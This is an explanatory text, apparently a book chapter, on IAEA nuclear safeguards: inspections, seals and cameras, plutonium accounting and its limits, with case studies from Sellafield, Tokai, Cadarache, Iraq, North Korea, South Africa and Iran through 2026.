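The template agreement also limits routine inspections. A plant that neither holds nor handles more than 5 effective kilograms a year gets at most one a year. For larger plutonium plants, the annual maximum in person-days is 30 times the square root of the effective kilograms, with a floor of 450. The large reprocessing plant, which handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, could receive 30 × √8,000 = 2,683 person-days, enough for inspectors to be there all the time. The agency usually agrees to much less than the maximum,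 and in 1982 the agreed effort for all plants was about a quarter of it.

The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for others. A week is long enough to return borrowed material or put dummies in place. Paragraph 84 therefore allows the agency to carry out some routine inspections without notice, on dates chosen at random.

Random inspections are more likely to catch a diversion the longer its evidence lasts. If a state needs ten days to remove material from a store and hide the gap, one inspection a year on a random date has a 2.7% chance of falling within those days. With four such inspections a year, the chance that at least one does is 10.5%. These chances are small, but a state that knew the dates in advance could reduce them to zero.

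At fuel fabrication plants, inspectors can draw conclusions about all domestic transfers while being present for only some of them. The operator sends its production and shipping figures to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them, so it risks being caught whenever it reports a false one.

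At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors can enter the halls at short notice to look for higher enrichment and take swabs from surfaces. The rules for this access also keep the centrifuge design confidential. To catch sites that borrow material from each other to hide a shortfall, the IAEA sometimes inspects several sites at once or within a short time. A reactor that has lent fuel assemblies to its neighbour then can't show them to its own inspectors.

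### Preserving an earlier measurement

Inspectors visit the average site only about twice a year. Between visits, the IAEA relies on containment and surveillance, mainly seals and cameras. These give it continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that allows it to treat an earlier measurement as still valid.

Suppose inspectors check 176 of the 400 plutonium containers in January and then seal the only door of the store. At each of the next eleven monthly inspections they can check the seal instead of measuring another 176 containers, which saves 1,936 container checks a year. But an intact seal would not reveal a mistake in the January check, such as a missing container that inspectors overlooked.

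The IAEA uses passive and active seals. Passive seals have no electronics and work only once. Each has a number and unique markings, so that nobody can replace it with a copy. Active seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, often of optical fibre, and records every time somebody opens it. Inspectors also have to examine the container, because somebody could cut through the bottom and leave the seal on the lid intact. The IAEA may also seal a heavy cask to a fixed object, so that inspectors don't have to lift it to check the underside.

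A seal suits a store that nobody needs to enter, or a reactor that stays closed between refuellings. Some reactors now run for 18 months without opening. In a year with no refuelling, inspectors rely on the seal from their last check of the core and verify the fuel when the vessel next opens. A spent fuel pond is too busy for a seal, but a camera can cover it because nobody can remove an assembly without a large, heavy cask. The camera takes pictures at intervals much shorter than the time needed to load a cask, and inspectors compare the casks in the pictures with the shipments in the operator's records.

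Some instruments measure material while no inspector is there. Heavy-water reactors discharge fuel bundles while running, too often for an inspector to watch each one, so detectors near the core and along the route to the storage pond count them. Other instruments detect used fuel passing through an opening. At research reactors, instruments calculate the reactor's power from the flow and temperature of its coolant, which can reveal whether the operator has run it to make undeclared plutonium.

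This equipment sits in a plant that belongs to the party under inspection, so the IAEA puts it in tamper-indicating cases, encrypts the data, and authenticates them to show that they come from the right instrument. Where the state agrees, instruments also send data and reports on their own condition to the IAEA's offices. A technician can then repair a failing camera before the gap in the record exceeds the timeliness goal.

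### When a seal or camera fails

A seal can be broken or a camera can lose its view without any material going missing. Staff may break a seal to open a door in an emergency, and cameras can't see when the lights fail or a crane is in the way. The operator or the state must tell the IAEA by the fastest means available if somebody has broken a seal or may have to. The agency treats each case as an anomaly and settles it by verifying the material again. At the plutonium store, that would mean another 176 checks. For a light-water reactor, the 1985 plan set aside two or three person-days to re-establish the inventory.

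Sampling works well when inspectors can easily reach and measure the material. Once the operator has welded used fuel into a storage canister, however, they cannot look at the assemblies again. For such material the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures at once, so that if one fails, the other still covers the material. This gives weaker protection if the same event could disable both. A power cut could stop two cameras, for example, but would not affect a passive seal. At some plants the IAEA also has a system that compares the operator's declarations with the agency's own instrument readings and notifies the operator when the agency has everything it needs, so that welding can go ahead.

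A new measurement can show what is in the store today, but not everything that happened during a gap in monitoring. If a camera at a reactor was out of action for two months, inspectors can count the declared assemblies afterwards and find all of them present. But they would need other evidence, such as the reactor's power record, to tell whether undeclared fuel had entered and left the reactor in that time. As the IAEA has found in Iran, the longer the gap and the more places it affects, the less inspectors can re-establish with a new count.

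## Losses that large plants could not explain

Inspectors can count containers and seal a store, but they depend much more on the material balance when plutonium is flowing through pipes or settling as dust inside a machine. The table lists four plants where a lot of plutonium seemed to be missing or turned up in the wrong place. Nobody found evidence of diversion at any of them.

| Plant | Plutonium | Significant quantities | Time before it came out | What revealed it |
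|---|---|---|---|---|
| THORP reprocessing plant, UK | 160 kg | 20 | About eight months (2004–05) | The accounts, then a camera |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg | 26 | Up to 25 years (1977–2003) | The accounts |
| Tokai fuel plant, Japan | 70 kg | 9 | Some years (public in 1994) | Pressure from a campaign group, though the IAEA said it already knew |
| Cadarache fuel plant, France | 31 kg more than the estimate | 4 | Years (found in 2009) | Dismantling |

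Britain and France are nuclear-weapon states, so no comprehensive safeguards agreement covered THORP or Cadarache, although Euratom inspected both. Plants under such agreements face the same accounting problems.

### The leak at Sellafield

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and piped the solution into two accountancy tanks, where staff weighed and sampled it. The tanks hung on rods from the roof of a shielded cell. According to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), the design originally had blocks to stop the tanks moving sideways. The designers removed the blocks from the design, apparently without working out how the movement would affect the pipes. A feed pipe began to leak before 28 August 2004, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture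 clubbed*, and probably broke completely around 15 January 2005.

A camera inspection revealed the leak on 20 April 2005. By then 83,000 litres of solution lay on the floor of the cell, three and a half times the capacity of the tank. World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* puts the spilled solution's contents at 22 tonnes of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium, while the US Department of Energy gives 19 tonnes of uranium. At a typical concentration of 250 g of uranium per litre, the solution would have held 20.8 tonnes, so either figure is plausible.

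The accounts had shown the loss well before April. In July and August 2004, the shipper/receiver difference was slightly outside its normal range, but the safeguards staff were not concerned. In March 2005 they found a large discrepancy and blamed an error in a complicated calculation. A new calculation in April confirmed that 19 tonnes of uranium had disappeared over three reprocessing campaigns, and managers sent in the camera.

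Staff had also missed more direct signs. Two samples taken from the cell's sumps in November 2004 and February 2005 contained uranium, and investigators found no evidence that anyone acted on either result. The level gauge in the sump gave more than 100 false alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two of them. When the camera went in, the gauge showed a normal level because somebody had set its air supply wrongly. Staff and managers believed that a new, fully welded plant could not lose that much material, although a leak there in 1998 had also gone unnoticed for a long time.

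Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006), by the consulting engineer John Large, adds that the safeguards department failed to get its message through to management. It also found that staff often completed the accounts for a batch well after the batch had passed through the whole plant, sometimes months after. Accounts that late cannot meet even the three-month goal for plutonium in irradiated fuel.

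The uranium probably made the loss much easier to detect. For a plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel and 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the IAEA's expected values give a sigma-MUF of 6.4 tonnes for uranium and 80 kg for plutonium. At a false alarm probability of 1%, an annual test would have an 87% chance of detecting the loss of 22 tonnes of uranium, but only a 37% chance of detecting the loss of 160 kg of plutonium. A state that took plutonium after the plant had separated it would not change the uranium balance.

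In March 2005, nobody could have ruled out diversion from the accounts alone, because a leak and a theft produce the same gap. Theft was very unlikely, though, since the solution was intensely radioactive and people could not easily enter the cell. The camera showed that the solution had leaked, and the operator recovered it in May. The plant later received permission to restart. In early 2006, its owner preferred to abandon the damaged tank and use the other one, measuring the solution by volume instead of weight.

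### A shortfall that grew for 25 years

In January 2003, Japan's science ministry reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The ministry denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The plant had extracted 6,890 kg, so the shortfall was 2.9% of the expected total. It averaged about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year.

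The expected total came from calculations of how much plutonium the reactors had produced, not from measurements. In April the ministry published a revised explanation, described in *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003). The ministry said that 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, some of which the plant had since solidified into glass. Another 29 kg consisted of short-lived isotopes, presumably plutonium-241 that had decayed. The ministry also said that it is difficult to estimate how much plutonium forms in a reactor, which presumably explains the remaining 71 kg.

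The 29 kg figure is plausible. With the same share of plutonium-241 as in the earlier spent fuel example, 7,100 kg of plutonium would lose 29 kg to decay in about eight months, and spent fuel usually waits longer than that before reprocessing. The waste figure is less reassuring because it changed from January, when officials presumed that 94 kg was in waste water, according to Dawn.

The IAEA had known about the waste problem for years. It had inspected the plant since 1977, and in 1996 it agreed with Japan to take random samples of the waste already in the storage tanks. In UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei says the agency "remains confident" that no material was diverted. The agency was helping the plant introduce better measurements and expected the corrected amounts to match its own verification data.

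That is good evidence, but it came late. For up to 19 years, the figures for plutonium going into the waste tanks were inaccurate, and the later estimate of 106 kg is about 13 significant quantities. A state that had taken the plutonium could have offered the same explanation, and inspectors could have disproved it only by sampling the tanks. Sampling cannot confirm what happened to the 71 kg, because the fuel no longer exists in its original form. For that amount, the IAEA depends on its own records of what entered the plant and on the absence of any other sign of diversion.

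### Dust in the glove boxes

Plants that make mixed oxide fuel handle plutonium as a powder inside glove boxes, which are sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Some of the powder, called hold-up, settles in corners that nobody can clean.

In May 1994, Japanese officials admitted that 70 kg of plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes at the fuel plant at Tokai, which is separate from the reprocessing plant. According to The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium*, this was enough for nine bombs. WISE (1994) quoted a spokesman for the operator as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line". The Nuclear Control Institute, a US campaign group, asked the State Department to press for the plant's closure.

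The IAEA said that it had known of the hold-up and did not question it. *INFCIRC/452* (1994) records this in an angry statement by North Korea, which was itself suspected of hiding plutonium and accused the agency of favouring Japan. Even if the IAEA knew how much dust there was supposed to be, it still had to measure it. At the 11% error expected for plutonium in a waste drum, the uncertainty on 70 kg is 7.8 kg, almost one significant quantity. Dust spread through machinery is probably harder to measure than plutonium in a drum.

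The nuclear critic Jinzaburo Takagi told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*) that diversion was improbable, but warned that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not say exactly where the plutonium was. The operator later cleaned out the equipment and recovered most of the dust, which was stronger evidence than any measurement through the walls.

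The plant at Cadarache in southern France made plutonium fuel from the early 1960s until about 2003. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, held the licence, and AREVA ran the plant. When dismantling began in 2009, they expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in some 450 glove boxes. By October, workers had collected 22 kg and the CEA expected a total of 39 kg, according to *Incident on the ATPu nuclear facility (Cadarache CEA site)*, a notice from ASN, the French nuclear regulator.

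The operator noticed the excess at a stocktaking on 17 June 2009. IRSN (2009), the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, says that some stations had yielded several times what the plant's tracking software predicted. IRSN's director general, Jacques Repussard, told parliament that workers had recovered 14.2 kg from equipment recorded as holding 7.5 kg, much of it by sweeping with brushes after removing the large machines. One glove box contained 10.5 kg, more than a significant quantity, when the operator had expected at most 1.8 kg in any box (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 23*, 2009).

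At that same stocktaking, the balance for the whole plant was 1.989 kg, within its margin of 2.4 kg either way. In 2002, however, the discrepancy had clearly exceeded its margin, and inspectors had also found containers whose contents differed from the declared amounts. The authorities summoned the CEA and AREVA in April 2004 to explain this and propose corrections, but the dust remained undiscovered for another five years.

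The plant handled about 3 tonnes of plutonium a year in its last decade. IRSN put the average discrepancy between 1998 and 2005 at 0.36% of the flow, better than the international value of 0.5%, but at 3 tonnes a year 0.36% is about 11 kg. At the international value, sigma-MUF would be 15 kg and the threshold 35 kg. If the extra 31 kg had built up evenly over ten years, the annual test would have had less than a 2% chance of detecting it in any one year.

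While unrecorded dust collects in a plant, the books should show an apparent loss. François Poncelet's *Le démantèlement de l'ATPu* (2018), a history of the dismantling written for a retirees' association, explains how such losses can disappear from the books. Accountants generally recorded plutonium that might be hidden by measurement errors as dust in waste. That may be an honest assumption, but a state could use the same entry to hide a diversion. Repussard also suggested that the finished fuel might have contained slightly less plutonium than its label stated, for example 6.99% instead of 7%. The numbers fit, since 0.2% of 20 tonnes is 40 kg.

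*Large discrepancy in amount of plutonium at shutdown French MOX plant* (Marignac, 2009) called the case a failure of an accountancy system that should guarantee that no significant quantity goes missing unnoticed. The CEA described the discrepancy as within safety limits and said it had told the regulator informally in June. Repussard replied to critics in parliament that accountancy was never the main protection for the plutonium, because hold-up was too hard to estimate. He said guards, sealed glove boxes, access controls and radiation monitors protected it, and none had failed.

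Marignac seems right about the accounts, and Repussard about the risk of theft. However, the operator and the state ran the guards and access controls, so these measures are reassuring about theft but much less so about diversion by the government.

The regulator suspended dismantling, rated the incident at level 2 of 7 and criticised the operator for reporting it late. A court fined the CEA €15,000 in 2012. The operator revised its method for estimating hold-up, and IRSN recommended that every plant handling fissile powder explain how it tracks deposits and avoids underestimating them. Dismantling ended in 2016.

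### The critics' argument

The earlier calculations showed that an annual balance at a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year has almost no chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that safeguards on large plutonium plants could not meet the IAEA's own goal. The physicist Edwin Lyman pointed out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (2005) that the crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention towards secret plants. He argued that the foundation of safeguards was still the ability to verify the plutonium in declared plants.

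*Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, adds that a MUF below one significant quantity each year can add up to more than one over several years. CNIC also compared the 259 kg of plutonium that Tokai separated in 2004 with the roughly 3.5 tonnes planned for test runs at the new Rokkasho plant. With a 1% error, sigma-MUF would be 2.6 kg at Tokai and 35 kg at Rokkasho.

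The four cases strengthen this argument, because the calculation assumes that the plant has measured everything. At Tokai and Cadarache, some of the biggest errors came from poorly measured waste and dust, and from reactor calculations used in place of proper measurements. At THORP, the staff had a discrepancy large enough to notice but did not believe it. Critics can reasonably conclude that real plants do worse than the formula suggests. Some go further and argue that states without nuclear weapons should not run large plutonium plants at all.

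### Rokkasho and the reply

The IAEA, governments and operators reply that the balance is only one of several measures. The Japanese government pointed out to its critics that surveillance and seals also matter. The fullest version of this approach is at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, designed it to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Rokkasho is the same size as the large reprocessing plant in the earlier calculations.

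Planning began before construction, with governments and the IAEA discussing methods for large reprocessing plants from the late 1980s in a forum called LASCAR. The agency then worked with Japan and the operator on the design. Inspectors examined the cells and their pipework while people could still enter the cells, to check that the plant matched its drawings and had no undeclared route for removing solution. Cameras and radiation detectors follow fuel assemblies from the pond to the machine that cuts them up. An on-site laboratory analyses samples without the delay of shipping them to Austria, and near-real-time accountancy provides frequent balances. Neutron detectors around the powder-handling equipment estimate the hold-up, which caused so much trouble at the Tokai fuel plant.

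The plant also uses process monitoring, in which instruments continuously record conditions such as the level, density and temperature of the solution in a tank. If a tank sends 1,000 litres to the next one, the levels should show that volume leaving the first and arriving in the second, after allowing for evaporation and any liquid left in the pipe. A level that falls with no recorded transfer needs an explanation. Monitoring can also show that an operator has drawn solution from a tank at an odd time, or replaced it with water, which would lower the density.

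THORP shows how useful this could be. Spread evenly over the eight months, the leak comes to about 2,500 litres a week. A plant of Rokkasho's size, processing solution of the same strength, would handle about 80,000 litres a week, so the leak would be about 3% of the flow. Tank instruments can detect much smaller differences than that, so someone who compared the levels and trusted the result would probably have found the leak within weeks.

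Process monitoring would also detect many abrupt diversions. At the concentration of the THORP solution, 8 kg of plutonium takes up about 4,000 litres, nearly a fifth of a tank. But once a plant has separated the plutonium and concentrated it to, say, 200 g per litre, 8 kg fits into 40 litres, so instruments there have to detect a much smaller change.

The reply is weaker for protracted diversion. Stealing 155 g a week would take 80 of each week's 80,000 litres, or 0.1%, which is about the systematic error expected of a good accountancy tank. After the solution is concentrated to 200 g per litre, it would take less than a litre a week. The state would need a regular route out of a shielded system, such as a hidden pipe or a false sample, and design checks and surveillance might reveal it. The argument therefore depends on inspectors having found every route when they checked the design, and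 on nobody having added one since.

These measures produce evidence that a balance can't, and they make diversion riskier for the state. But the chance that cameras, tank records and design checks would together detect a loss of 8 kg is not known, whereas an outsider can calculate that chance for the annual statistical test. At a plant of this size, safeguards have to rely mostly on the measures that INFCIRC/153 treats as complements to accountancy.

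More instruments also produce more alarms. At THORP, more than 100 false alarms were part of the reason staff ignored the gauge. IAEA inspectors should be less likely to ignore alarms, because they have no production target and take the possibility of diversion seriously, but they still need the operator to explain many alarms.

Rokkasho separated plutonium in test runs between 2006 and 2008, but it has never run commercially. In August 2024 the owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the financial year ending in March 2027, and JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, reports that reprocessing recovered no additional plutonium in 2025. Inspectors have therefore never had to account for a full year's throughput of 8 tonnes of plutonium there.

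## Material that was never declared or could no longer be checked

The material missing at THORP, Tokai and Cadarache had been recorded in the books, but a state can also keep material out of them. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if the listed material exists as described, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare.

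MUF, the D statistic and sampling plans all test the correctness of what a state has declared. For example, inspectors use the operator's list to decide how many of the 400 plutonium containers to check. If the state keeps ten more in an undeclared building, inspectors could measure all 400 and find nothing wrong.

From the start, the IAEA's task under paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 included checking that states' declarations were complete, but until 1991 the agency mostly checked what states had declared.

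### Iraq: correct accounts and a hidden programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. About twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and checked its research reactor fuel, some of it highly enriched. They returned in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and found all the fuel in place.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq, and inspectors soon discovered a large weapons programme. Iraq had built plants to separate uranium isotopes with huge electromagnets, a method the United States used during the Second World War and later gave up. It was also working on centrifuges and a bomb design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspectors had no right to enter.

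Accountancy had been correct about the declared fuel but had not revealed the secret enrichment programme. The secret plants used uranium from undeclared stocks and Iraq's own ore, so nothing was missing from any declared account. The decisive evidence came from satellite photographs, a defector and unrestricted inspections. On 28 June 1991, inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the magnet equipment and photographed it while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme days later. By then the programme had produced only small amounts of low enriched uranium.

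Even the declared fuel was at risk of diversion. In 1995 Iraq revealed that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel and make one bomb from it. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq could have done much of the work before inspectors counted the fuel again. The war stopped the project, and the IAEA later accounted for the fuel and removed it from Iraq.

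### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. In its opening declaration, it reported separating about 90 g of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single campaign in 1990. That is about a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant. Laboratories can date plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If t is the number of years since separation,

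americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This leaves out the decay of the americium, which is negligible over a few years. Plutonium separated in March 1990 should have had a ratio of about 0.115 in June 1992. The ratio would have been 0.171 if the plutonium had been separated a year earlier, and 0.062 if it had been separated a year later. The method works on a tiny sample because the ratio does not depend on the amount of plutonium.

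The analysts found plutonium of several ages and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the separated plutonium, and the two should have matched if they came from the same fuel. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it declared, but the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

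To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites that, judging by American satellite images, probably held waste from reprocessing. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council.

Inspectors could also have settled the question by examining the reactor fuel. If the roughly 8,000 rods in the core had been there since the reactor started in 1986, North Korea could not have secretly removed a full core and reprocessed it. Inspectors planned to measure selected rods from known positions to see how long each had been in the reactor. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the core quickly without keeping track of the rods' positions, and the IAEA reported that it could no longer reconstruct the core's history. The amount of plutonium separated before 1992 remains uncertain. North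 Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### South Africa: checking the opening balance

The balance equation for a country's first accounting period starts from an opening inventory that the state reports. If the state leaves 30 kg of highly enriched uranium out of that inventory, every later balance can still close. South Africa posed this problem when it joined the NPT in July 1991, after making highly enriched uranium for more than a decade outside comprehensive safeguards. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining.

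The IAEA had already begun to reconstruct what the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba had produced. Its inspectors went through years of operating and accounting records and compared the uranium-235 in the feed with that in the product and tails. At first the figures did not agree.

The tails are a large source of uncertainty in this calculation. Suppose a plant has produced 500 tonnes of tails, and their recorded enrichment is wrong by 0.01 percentage points. The error in the balance is 500,000 kg × 0.0001 = 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. Old records of waste and equipment losses add to the uncertainty. After measuring more of the material and studying the plant's operation in more detail, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the amounts were consistent with South Africa's declaration, given the normal uncertainties.

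The balance alone could not have ruled out a small hidden stock. The agency also relied on interviews with people who had worked on the weapons, records of how the uranium had returned from the weapons to civil stocks, and visits to any place it asked to see. It also watched South Africa make its test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. South Africa's cooperation mattered much more than the quality of its old measurements. North Korea's programme was far smaller and had a shorter history, but inspectors could not reconstruct it because the government withheld the evidence.

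### Searching for traces

The Board first responded to Iraq in February 1992 by reaffirming that the IAEA could carry out special inspections at undeclared places. It also began requiring states to report a new plant as soon as they decide to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. Iraq's agreement had required it to submit design information only 180 days before a plant received nuclear material. Under that rule, a state could build an entire enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

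In 1993 the agency began a wider review, called Programme 93+2 because it was meant to take two years. Some of the resulting measures needed no new legal authority. The most important was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories look for traces of nuclear material. Processing uranium or plutonium almost always releases some dust, and cleaning rarely removes all of it.

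A mass spectrometer can measure the enrichment of a uranium dioxide grain one thousandth of a millimetre across, because even a grain that small, weighing about 6 picograms (trillionths of a gram), contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. Analysing particles one by one reveals what an average would hide. Suppose a cloth from a plant that declares 4.5% enrichment holds 10,000 particles at 4.5% and one equally large particle at 60%. The average would be 4.506%, which looks normal, but the one particle would show that somebody had handled uranium far above the declared level.

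However, a particle does not show how much material there was, and it may have come from somewhere else. Inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, and later concluded that most of them had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. In January 2023, particles at the Fordow plant contained uranium enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA found no accumulation of uranium at that level. In both cases, inspectors needed records, interviews and measurements to explain the particles.

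### The Additional Protocol

Other measures required states to accept new obligations. The Board approved the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as researching the fuel cycle, making centrifuge parts and exporting specialised equipment. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which in Iraq would have included the buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors never entered.

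The protocol also gives the IAEA "complementary access" to places beyond the agreed measurement points. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can take environmental samples on the site and ask for access elsewhere to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The state may restrict what they see to protect trade secrets or security, and the agency must not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

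These limits reflect the same fears for commercial secrets as in 1970. Some states without nuclear weapons also asked why they should accept new duties when the weapon states were not disarming. By 2025, 138 states with comprehensive agreements had accepted the protocol. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not, and Egypt has pointed to Israel, which remains outside the NPT. Because the protocol is voluntary, the states that most need such scrutiny can refuse it, or stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021.

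The added information allows the IAEA to draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The first finding rests on measurements with known errors, while the value of the second depends on how likely the agency's search was to find something. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that likelihood, but if the agency had a 20% chance each year of noticing a hidden plant, it would still miss the plant for five years running about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

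### Planning for the state as a whole

Information about a whole country also helps the IAEA decide where to inspect, which is the idea behind the state-level approach. In a country with one power reactor and no known reprocessing plant, a government that wanted to make a weapon from spent fuel would have to divert at least two assemblies, build a secret reprocessing plant and turn the plutonium into metal. Counting assemblies more often would help detect only the first step. The agency may learn more by spending the money on satellite images, trade records and environmental samples, which could reveal the plant.

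The approach caused a dispute in the Board and the General Conference, especially from 2012. Russia was the most prominent critic, and several developing countries shared some of its concerns. The critics said the Safeguards Criteria treated every state alike, whereas the new method let officials in Vienna make subjective or political judgements. They also objected to the use of information from foreign intelligence services, which might be false or selective, and feared the IAEA was giving itself powers that governments had never approved.

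In 2013 and 2014, the agency replied that the approach created no new rights and would apply to every state with a safeguards agreement. It said it would base differences in how it treated states on six objective factors, such as a state's fuel cycle and the technical ability of its national accounting system.

The concern about intelligence is well founded. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. But the agency discovered this by checking the documents, which suggests that it should test such information rather than refuse it. In 1991 and 1993, intelligence also led inspectors to real evidence that accountancy had missed. The critics' objection about transparency is stronger, since other governments can't check whether the agency treats similar states alike.

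### Iran: a measured stock that inspectors can no longer find

Iran has had problems with both completeness and correctness. The IAEA investigated its covert nuclear activities from 2002 to 2015 and opened another major investigation in 2019 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). On 12 June 2025, while inspectors were still closely checking the declared stock, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

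The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates the stock on the day of the first attack. The agency based the estimate on Iran's declarations, inspections up to 12 June, and how the plants had operated before. The table shows the uranium held as hexafluoride, by weight of uranium. The last two columns are upper limits, because the agency gives enrichment only as "up to" a level.

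| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The other 8 kg is probably about a week's production, because the stock had grown by 32.3 kg in the 27 days since the previous report. At that rate, Iran was adding about one significant quantity every five weeks.

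On 30 July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that its timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month, so verification was already overdue. The letter, described in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), shows that the one-month goal still applies in at least one country. By 13 November 2026, the date of the newest report, inspectors had not seen the stock for 17 months, and verification was about 16 months late. Verification of low enriched uranium, which has a one-year goal, had been overdue since June 2026. The conversion time for 60% hexafluoride is only one to three weeks.

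Accountancy still shows, to within a small margin, what uranium Iran had in June 2025, but not how much of it survived the bombing, where it is, or whether anyone has moved it. On the day of the first attack, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that the country would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. The agency replied that Iran must declare any transfer. It has received no report on the affected material since.

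Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but inspectors could not tell what the vehicles were doing. As hexafluoride, the 60% stock weighs only about 650 kg, so a few vehicles could carry it away. In June 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. In October he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports. Both statements suggest that a rapid move to a bomb is less likely, but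 neither confirms where the uranium is.

Iran announced a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in its November 2026 report that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant because it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021, so the IAEA lost the early notice that the Board had introduced after Iraq.

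By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors visit every facility that the attacks had not damaged at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. After further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant. Bushehr is an item facility with low enriched fuel, so it is among the easiest places in Iran to verify and among the least worrying.

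Iran argues that the attacks and continuing threats make normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It has reason to worry that information about the location of its uranium could help an attacker. The IAEA has offered to take security concerns into account, but says a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The Cairo agreement of September 2025 set out procedures for inspections, but Iran declared it terminated in November.

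A diplomatic attempt in 2026 also failed. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) describes a memorandum of 17 June between the American and Iranian presidents. It envisaged diluting the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Diluting all the 60% material to 4.5% with natural uranium would cut it from 10.6 significant quantities to about four, and a state would need far longer to make a weapon from it. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

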